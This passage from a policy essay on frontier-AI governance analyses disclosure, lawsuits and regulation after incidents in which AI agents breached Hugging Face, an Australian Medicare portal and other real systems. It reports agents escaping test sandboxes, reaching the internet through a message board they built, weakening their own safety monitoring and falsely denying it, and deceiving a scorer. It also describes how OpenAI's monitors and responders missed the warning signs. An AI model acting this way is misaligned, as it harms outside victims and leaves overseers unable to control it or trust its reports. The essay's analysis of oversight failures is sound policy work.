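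The investigators also admitted that they knew a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigations, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI, but investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to soften their criticism.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants, which includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* would make such investigations compulsory for incidents above a set level of severity. The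 commenter would have them work like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes without needing the airline's permission.

### Four other cases

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

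Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had given the models internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned despite the setup error, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour.

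In July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated it as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 9 October Anthropic published an account of this and other unintended actions on real websites.

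The last case stayed inside OpenAI. On 20 October, the company described two recent episodes in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

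| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Those affected learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | By 16 July, through Hugging Face's own detection | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September | By 23 September |
| Claude in outside systems | During earlier tests | Apparently after 21 July | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September |
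| False police tip | July | Within about two months | About two months later | 9 October |
| Weakened monitoring | Shortly before the report | Unclear | No outside victim known | 20 October |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role nine days after the break-in began, while the Australian government waited at least two months to be told. Hugging Face had already caught the intruder and gone public, but the Australian government and the Philadelphia police had to wait for the developer to find the problem and tell them. Five cases are too few to prove that companies give notice sooner when the victim has already detected the incident, but the pattern makes sense because a company has less reason to hurry when nobody is looking for it.

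On 28 July OpenAI announced that its review was finding a small number of other cases and that it would notify the owners of the services directly. The review may have taken several more weeks to reach the Medicare breach, or OpenAI may have known about the breach and waited, which would be much worse. The dates in the Medicare case don't show which happened.

### What OpenAI's controls caught

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to agents exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

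A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company closed the routes it knew about and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The people leading the response didn't grasp how important the message board was, and by the next day agents had built another one and were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. The failures to act seem more serious. People at OpenAI had noticed the behaviour at least twice, but what they knew either didn't reach anyone who would stop the tests or didn't persuade them, which in the Forum's terms was a failure of information sharing inside a single company.

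OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, though OpenAI had improved the system with the benefit of hindsight, and the people who got the alarm in June let the run continue.

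OpenAI has since worked on both problems. It now requires these monitors whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, isolating its test environments more strictly, and training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. It locked away the prototype's weights and ended all work with the prototype. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused two weeks of training for models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold.

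The 30-minute rule is probably the most valuable change, because it reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. But the rule works only if an alert goes off. The October cases are worrying because an agent that can weaken the monitoring might prevent the alert.

OpenAI's formal governance doesn't seem to have helped before the attack. Its Safety and Security Committee received regular briefings afterwards, but its power to block a release is of little use against a prototype that nobody plans to release.

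### What rival labs did

OpenAI's announcement seems to have led other labs to look for similar problems, and within about two months it had helped expose a problem common to the industry. Soon after the announcement, Anthropic reported that its own models had breached real systems. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

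OpenAI could have alerted other labs sooner through the Frontier Model Forum's private channel. The Forum's members had agreed more than a year earlier to share information on hacking and autonomous behaviour. If OpenAI had described the message board to the other members in late May, they could have checked their own tests before the attack on Hugging Face. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI did so, and Anthropic was unlikely to receive a warning that hadn't reached the right people within OpenAI. Hugging Face was outside the arrangement because the Forum has piloted sharing only among its six members.

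In September, the labs went beyond sharing and publicly proposed slowing down together. This might reduce the number of future incidents, but it did not help Australia or the Philadelphia police, who needed someone to tell them what had happened.

### Did anyone have a duty to report?

The Hugging Face attack, like Tern's hypothetical $40 million break-in, probably wasn't a reportable incident under California's SB 53. The closest fit is the provision on models that deceive their developer, but it excludes tests designed to reveal such deception, and the Hugging Face agents mostly tried to deceive a scorer. The provision better fits an agent that weakens real monitoring and then denies doing so. It is therefore harder to say whether OpenAI's October cases were reportable, even though they did no known damage.

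Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report on either incident, because California keeps such reports confidential. New York's law wasn't yet in force, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's law covers models being tested.

A duty to report near misses might have done more good. If the deadlines had run from the alarm of 27 June, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, well before the attack, and California's 15 days on 12 July, in the middle of it. These dates count against the Forum's preference for leaving early warnings to voluntary channels, since no voluntary warning seems to have gone out. But the Forum is right that a duty to report doesn't give the authority the ability to respond. An official who received OpenAI's notice on 30 June would have had about a week to see the significance of something that OpenAI's own responders had missed.

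### Governments turn to general law

In August, without waiting for a statute on AI incidents, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). The attorneys general were still working with incomplete information. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, although OpenAI had never intended to release it. Fortune complained on 18 August, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the public still didn't know what OpenAI had asked the agents to do.

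**California v. OpenAI.** Attorney General Rob Bonta, who also enforces SB 53, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls. The complaint relies on two bodies of state law much older than SB 53.

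Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI's continued development of dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. California cities and counties have used public nuisance law to make paint companies pay for removing lead from homes.

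OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major lab has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Similar failures at rival labs are a weak defence against a charge of misleading the public. The new safeguards are a better argument against a court order, because a judge might find that OpenAI has already fixed what the state complains about. Bonta cites the October monitoring cases and will presumably use them in reply.

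California wants OpenAI to change its practices, return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties calculated that way against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. Either way, an order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

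In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer-protection investigation begun over the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

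A subpoena isn't an accusation, and the FTC had announced no charges by early December. If it brings a case, it can allege unfairness as well as deception. Unfairness requires a likely and substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This could be hard to prove, because the known victims were a website, a government and a police force, and none of them was harmed as a customer. Deception looks easier to prove. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

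**The Public Citizen suit.** On 12 November Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Lead plaintiff Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer law as Bonta but makes a much broader claim. The practices it calls unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

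The plaintiffs draw their evidence largely from the companies' own leaders. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly" and cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These statements show that the companies knew of the danger, but knowing that a product is dangerous doesn't make developing it unlawful.

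Unlike Bonta, the plaintiffs are private parties, so they can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. They may meet that test, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can do so by spending resources to counter the practice it objects to. Persuading a single judge to halt an industry will be much harder. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no court appears to have ruled on either California suit since.

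### What the disclosures leave out

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to his investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public. If he is right, this is fairly strong evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves out a good deal, because the larger number came to light only through a state investigation. Many of the undisclosed incidents may be trivial, though, and a company shouldn't have to announce every failed attempt to open a blocked website.

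The number of incidents a lab discloses is a poor basis for ranking labs, because it depends on how many the lab detects and chooses to publish as well as how many occur. Suppose one lab has 50 incidents, detects 40 and publishes 20, while another has 100, detects ten and publishes all ten. The second lab looks twice as safe, and more honest because it published everything it detected, but it had twice as many incidents and missed 90 of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more incidents than Google or Meta, perhaps because their models misbehave more or perhaps because they looked harder.

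Candour also carries legal risk. Bonta uses OpenAI's October report against it, and the non-profits use executives' warnings in much the same way, so a cautious lawyer at another lab might recommend publishing less. But Bonta's central claim is that OpenAI misled the public, and fuller disclosure would have weakened that claim. If the suit succeeds on that ground, it could give labs a reason to disclose more.

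The public record contains only incidents that a victim, a developer or an outside tester noticed. Britain's government testers reported a Claude incident separate from the four that Anthropic assessed. Labs can search their old logs for other incidents, but even the logs may be wrong, since the ExploitGym transcripts contained disguised commands.

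## Risks that no layer covers

A layer covers a risk only if it has a rule, someone to check compliance and a consequence for a breach. Europe has all three for biological misuse of powerful models sold there: the company must reduce the risk, the AI Office can test the model, and the Commission can impose a fine. The White House accord has a rule about outside audits, but nobody is responsible for confirming that an audit took place, and a company that skips one faces no penalty. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

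### Scoring 21 instruments against 29 risks

In a 2026 forum post, one author scored 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit and the frameworks of the leading labs, on how far each covers 29 kinds of risk. The score is 0 if the instrument doesn't mention the risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it contains some measures against it, and 3 if it also has means of enforcement. The 609 scores averaged 0.64. Only about 2% were 3s, almost all of them for the EU AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms.

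The labs' frameworks scored highest on the dangers most specific to frontier AI. Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, where the EU AI Act averaged 1.3, and 2.3 on security and conflict, where the Act averaged 0.5. But no company framework earned a 3, and Google DeepMind's scored zero on economic and systemic risks. Eleven risk categories scored close to zero everywhere. They included crisis co-ordination and monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while holding other goals.

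Only the author scored the texts, and another reader might have scored them differently. When two researchers independently scored the 2023 White House commitments on yes-or-no questions, they agreed only about three-quarters of the time. The averages can also make a covered risk look neglected. If one enforceable law fully covered a risk and the other 20 instruments ignored it, that risk would average 3/21, or 0.14. The scores measure what the texts mandate, not what companies do, and they predate the White House accord and the start of the EU's enforcement powers. The finding that enforcement is rare probably still holds, because two readers are less likely to disagree about whether a text contains a penalty than about whether it deserves a 1 or a 2.

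### Models used only inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) argued that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and that governance of this use appeared to be absent. One danger it describes is scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. A scheming model that helped build its successor might pass those goals on before any customer had used either model.

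The version of a model that staff use can also be more dangerous than the version the company sells. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal research system might also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do.

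Lawmakers have given the problem some attention. Kwon and Casper compared three laws with a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The table shows how each would treat a model that its developer never releases.

| Law or bill | What the regulator receives | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
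| California, SB 53 | Regular summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports | When internal use becomes "extensive" |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus a register of large developers | The same, and which internal models each developer has |
| EU AI Act and Code | A high-level framework and reports of serious incidents, with full model reports only for models on the market | Where exempt research ends and internal use begins |
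| Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Code, training data and model weights, on request | How the regulator learns whom to ask |

Both states require a company to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model extensively inside the company. If 20 researchers try a new model in March, 200 use it in April and 2,000 depend on it in May, the company can decide for itself when, or whether, its use became extensive enough to require a review.

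Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, although the company judged each change too small to disclose. California's regulator would then receive a summary of the company's assessment but not the test data behind it.

The Senate bill would give the Energy Department much better information, but only if officials already knew that a developer was covered. To find out, they would need to know how much computing power the developer had used or what its model could do, and the developer holds those facts. New York's register solves this problem by requiring large developers to identify themselves. According to Kwon and Casper, the Senate bill's ban on unapproved deployment would also not apply to a model that stayed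 in the company's custody.

The urgency of these risks depends on what internal models contribute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that such figures showed AI was a helpful tool, and that he didn't "really see the cause for concern". METR later found that AI help probably explained most of Anthropic's acceleration, which makes his position harder to defend.

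A more persuasive argument that the gap is modest is that existing law may already cover internal use. Stix and colleagues found that most of the definitions of "deploy" they examined could include more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper read the EU Act similarly, because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its exemption for scientific research should not extend to building commercial products. No court has tested that reading, and even if it holds, the Act may not cover a model that staff use only in San Francisco. Anthropic has gone further than the law by covering internal models in its risk reports and letting METR's staff work inside the company. At least one lab therefore now has rules and outside reviewers, but there is still no consequence for a company that uses a dangerous model internally in a way its own framework allows.

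### Rules that a company can rewrite

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large developer to follow its own framework, but both also let the developer change it.

Suppose Tern's framework says that two outside teams will each spend 100 hours trying to jailbreak a new model, and that Tern will not release the model if either succeeds. One team breaks the safeguards after 30 hours. If Tern releases the model anyway, it violates its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

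Tern could instead amend the framework on 2 June to require only that it "consider further safeguards" after a successful jailbreak, and release the model on 3 June. It would have until 2 July to publish the new version and justify the change. Tern would then have complied with its amended framework, even though the model and the jailbreak are the same as in the first case.

Tern would still run some risk during those 30 days. The attorney general might argue that the published version bound Tern until a new one replaced it, or that leaving the old promise on the website during the release misled the public. A careful lawyer would tell Tern to publish the amendment first. Doing so would remove most of the legal risk and take perhaps an afternoon, though it might bring bad press.

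Anthropic removed its pause commitment about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the statute required only that it publish the new policy with its reasons. Nothing suggests that any lab has changed its framework to release a model that had failed its tests. The two state laws also let each developer decide when it has modified a model enough to need new disclosures, though its framework must explain how it decides.

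There are good reasons to let companies revise their rules. Tests go out of date, as Anthropic's biology tests did, and companies would make very few promises if they could never withdraw them. The duty to explain material changes publicly also helps if customers, staff or officials react, though evidence from broken pledges suggests they often don't.

Legislators could close the loophole and still keep most of this flexibility. For example, they could require a company to publish any weaker safeguard 60 days before adopting it, and forbid the company from applying the change to a model it has already tested. Tern could then revise a bad rule for its next model, but not for the one that just failed its tests. The loophole matters less in Europe, because the Commission can find a company's protections inadequate even if the company followed its own framework.

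### Outsiders and open weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had not joined the Frontier Model Forum or signed the Seoul commitments, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot over privacy concerns. The order applied to the company's service, but anyone in Italy with suitable hardware could still download the model and run it.

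By the middle of February, the American company Perplexity had published a retrained version of DeepSeek's model that answered questions on Chinese politics which the original avoided. Most people would call that an improvement, but similar retraining can also remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, and DeepSeek can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

R1 would also have escaped the strictest duties in the laws aimed at frontier models. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the parameters active for each word fragment by the number of fragments in the training data, and then by six. The model underneath R1 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so

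6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The European Commission could designate such a model anyway, but California has no equivalent power. An American start-up with $400 million in revenue would also avoid most of the duties in both state laws, even if its model exceeded California's computing threshold.

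Developers outside the Western arrangements may still be subject to other rules. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Their promises on testing and security resemble those made in Seoul. DeepSeek must also meet China's requirements for public AI services when it operates there. Neither the commitments nor the requirements let a foreign government check what DeepSeek does before it publishes a model.

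Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months in cyber abilities. Software companies can use that time to find and fix flaws before everyone has a comparable tool. The delay helps much less with biology, because a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks can take years to develop.

One promising technical approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The models then resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, with no obvious damage to their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. The method would make misuse harder, but nobody can currently require a developer outside these arrangements to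 use it.

### Harm in another country

The Medicare breach arose from an American company's experiment and affected an Australian government system. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said that its model had entered non-public parts of a statistics service, but that the company had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Even if the breach had qualified as an incident under SB 53, OpenAI would have reported it to California. Kwon and Casper note that the state may pass such reports to its own legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government, a list that does not include foreign governments.

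Australia had leverage over OpenAI because the company does business there and has to obey Australian law. A victim in China would have much less, since OpenAI doesn't offer its products there. An American hospital harmed by a Chinese model would have the same problem with the model's developer, and it might not be able to find out who was running the model.

In September 2026, the US and China took a small step towards dealing with such cases. After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the nearly identical wording they used. Wu writes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps towards co-operation were important. Bessent said the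 channel would let either side quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. By mid-November, EconoTimes had found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning.

Those details could determine whether the channel works in an emergency. If AI agents escaped from an American lab and shut down a Chinese port, the US government would want to explain that this was an accident, and the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe it. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

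Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The two militaries' telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is about as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. The existing lines also have no staff who could judge what an AI incident meant.

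Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful, arguing in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks about shared risks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful. Their model is a long-running agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. This seems like the right goal, because an incident channel doesn't require either country to reveal its best models or slow down. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that limited bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate obstacle than strategic mistrust, since many agencies in each government have overlapping responsibilities for AI.

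After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has announced a way to check compliance, and the agreement would not apply if AI agents escaped from a civilian lab.

The US, Britain, Japan, Kenya, five other countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. A year later, its members renamed it to emphasise measurement and evaluation. They run joint tests, including one that compared how AI agents behave in different languages. A country with little expertise can learn how to judge a lab's evidence by taking part. But the network can't compel a developer to submit a model, and China is not a member.

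Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United Nations, which includes China, held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The think tank Chatham House doubts that the UN can do much more than keep governments talking, because seeking consensus tends to weaken agreements and the UN generally can't override a state that objects. Chatham House also reports that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights, while the US sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. It thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis.

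### Who could order a halt?

Suppose an evaluator embedded at an American lab concludes that an internal model is evading its monitoring and should be shut down immediately. The evaluator can tell the company and, if its contract allows, the public. The chief executive can shut the model down, but if the chief executive refuses, no American agency has a clear statutory power to order a shutdown.

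California's attorney general could ask a judge for an emergency order, but would have to show quickly that the company was probably breaking the law. The European Commission can restrict a model on the European market, but that would matter little for a model that no customer uses. The closest American precedent is the June directive on Mythos and Fable, which shows that the federal government can find a legal tool within days when it wants one. This is the strongest reason to think the gap is smaller than the statutes suggest. But the tool it found was export controls, which cover foreigners' access to technology and don't obviously let an official stop American engineers from running a model in an American data centre. An improvised power also has no published standard for when officials should use it.

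In June Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI and should require tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits stand out because they would restrict what a lab does with a model internally, before it has anything to release. Congress has not enacted any of these measures.

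An official with the power to order a halt would also need to know when to use it. Chatham House argues that governments lack the computing power and technical staff to evaluate models independently, so they depend on what developers tell them. It contrasts the €1 billion set aside to implement and enforce the EU's AI Act with an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026.

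That comparison makes the shortage look worse than it is. Most of the $527 billion pays for data centres and chips, and a regulator doesn't need to build a frontier model to examine one. Three investigators learned a lot about the Hugging Face attack in six days, and METR and the British institute, both with small staffs, have found serious flaws in labs' safeguards. A few dozen capable people with good access could probably judge most of the evidence that matters.

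Governments have few people who understand frontier models, and those people may work in the wrong agencies. California enforces SB 53 through its attorney general's office and sends incident reports to its emergency-services agency, while the federal government's model testers work at CAISI, which can't order anyone to do anything. If an incident happened on a Friday evening, an official would probably have to call METR or the lab itself to find someone who understood the model.

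## The arguments over which layer should lead

Most people in this debate accept that individual companies, labs working together, and governments all have a part to play, but they disagree about which should set the rules and which should play a supporting role. Most views are close to one of four positions, though few people hold any of them in pure form. Amodei, for example, has made much of the case for letting companies lead, but he now wants a law that could block his own company's products.

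### Companies first

1. Developers understand their models better than anyone outside.
2. Rules written before a danger has taken shape will mostly target the wrong things, and legislatures are slow to correct them.
3. Good practices spread from one company to others as they compete for staff, customers and public approval.
4. So careful developers should set the standard, and law should follow once the dangers are clear.

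In June 2026 Amodei defended the claim about early rules with an example from Anthropic's own scaling policy. He wrote that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort (an illustrative figure), while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite its policy in weeks, but Congress can't change a statute that quickly. This is why the company supported transparency laws in 2025 instead of safety standards.

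Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma can support acting early as well as waiting, because a legislature that waits for certainty may find the technology too entrenched to change.

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for the spread of good practice between companies, which happens partly because recruits tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to order the change. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

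Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals both to adopt its safeguards and to race, which is a bad trade-off if the safeguards are inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

Amodei's supporters can reply that safety practices have spread. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and Altman promised to copy its embedded evaluators. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which calls the strategy deeply flawed, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. There is much less evidence that practices that slow a company down have spread. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind credited Gemini's leap to self-improvement a day before Amodei asked for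 a legal limit on self-improvement.

Some people who favour self-regulation have no stake in a lab. An article in City Journal argues that self-regulation offers the best prospect for sensible measures, and cites an 1881 complaint that the railways had outgrown the government. The railways are an awkward precedent for self-regulation, since Congress created a federal commission to regulate them in 1887.

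### The state first

1. A developer collects the profit from moving quickly, while everyone shares the harm if something goes wrong.
2. Voluntary standards bind only the companies that accept them.
3. One careless developer can cause a catastrophe however careful the others are.
4. So only compulsory rules, applied to every developer, will be enough.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is a prominent advocate of this view. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he argues that labs should make decisions in the public interest. An earlier Brookings article, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, calls for uniform, enforceable standards because otherwise some companies will cut corners and leave society with the consequences. Beier and MacCarthy add that many Americans don't trust AI and that only swift action by Congress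 can restore it.

Karpf applies the argument to embedded evaluators. He argues that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills, a desk in the same office and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He has a point, but government inspectors are also paid much less than the people they inspect, so making inspection compulsory won't by itself remove the incentive to join the company. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after inspecting it might help.

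The argument also depends on the state being able to write good rules. It shows that somebody has to compel the least careful developer, but not that officials know what to require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this weakness in OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, describing their list of obligations as "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, a government can't learn much from comparable safety reports until somebody has settled on comparable tests.

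Lifland expects contested judgement calls and "many huge problems" if the government can block models, but he still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities. His view is persuasive for decisions that officials can reverse, such as delaying a release by a month, but less so for a badly drafted statute, which might stay in force for a decade.

### Licensed private regulators

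Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) to separate choosing goals from checking whether they are met.

1. Democratic governments should decide how much risk the public accepts.
2. Governments lack the skill and speed to check advanced AI themselves.
3. Private firms that compete for this work will develop the skill and keep improving their methods.
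4. The state can keep these firms honest by licensing them and withdrawing the licences of bad ones.
5. So the state should set the outcomes and require developers to hire a licensed firm to check them.

Suppose a government decides that no released model may significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. One licensed firm might test models by trying to jailbreak them, while another might run laboratory trials with volunteers. The government would track whether the models each firm passed turned out to be safe, rather than approve the firms' methods.

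The state may not be able to tell a good inspection firm from a lenient one. A city can compare restaurant inspectors by counting cases of food poisoning, but a firm that passes dangerous AI models may look faultless for years, until one of those models contributes to a catastrophe. Officials could hide a dangerous ability in a model, give the model to each firm, and see which firms find it, much as the quality manager in Braithwaite's study tested his laboratory staff. This would measure only how well firms find the kinds of flaw that officials know how to plant, but it would be much better than having no test.

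Developers would also have a reason to hire the most lenient firm. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework would counter this "evaluator shopping" with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. But if an agency assigns the evaluators, they no longer compete for customers, which removes much of the reason for having a market.

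In 2025, California legislators considered a version of the idea in Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Later bills elsewhere call such bodies independent verification organisations. The first version of SB 813 gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Legal protection gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, but it also weakens one of the few penalties they already face. Amodei wrote in November that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval.

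This position requires less technical skill from the government than the other three. It suits biological and cyber risks, where officials can describe the outcome they want, but works less well for loss of control because nobody has settled how to measure that risk.

### Resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, shift attention away from the labs. Two of them had earlier written the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, transformative but not a separate species. Filled out a little, the 2026 argument runs:

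1. Advanced AI is transformative and could bring broad benefits.
2. The speed of human and organisational change limits its effects more than its capabilities do.
3. So society has some time to prepare, and defences outside the labs can work whoever built the model.
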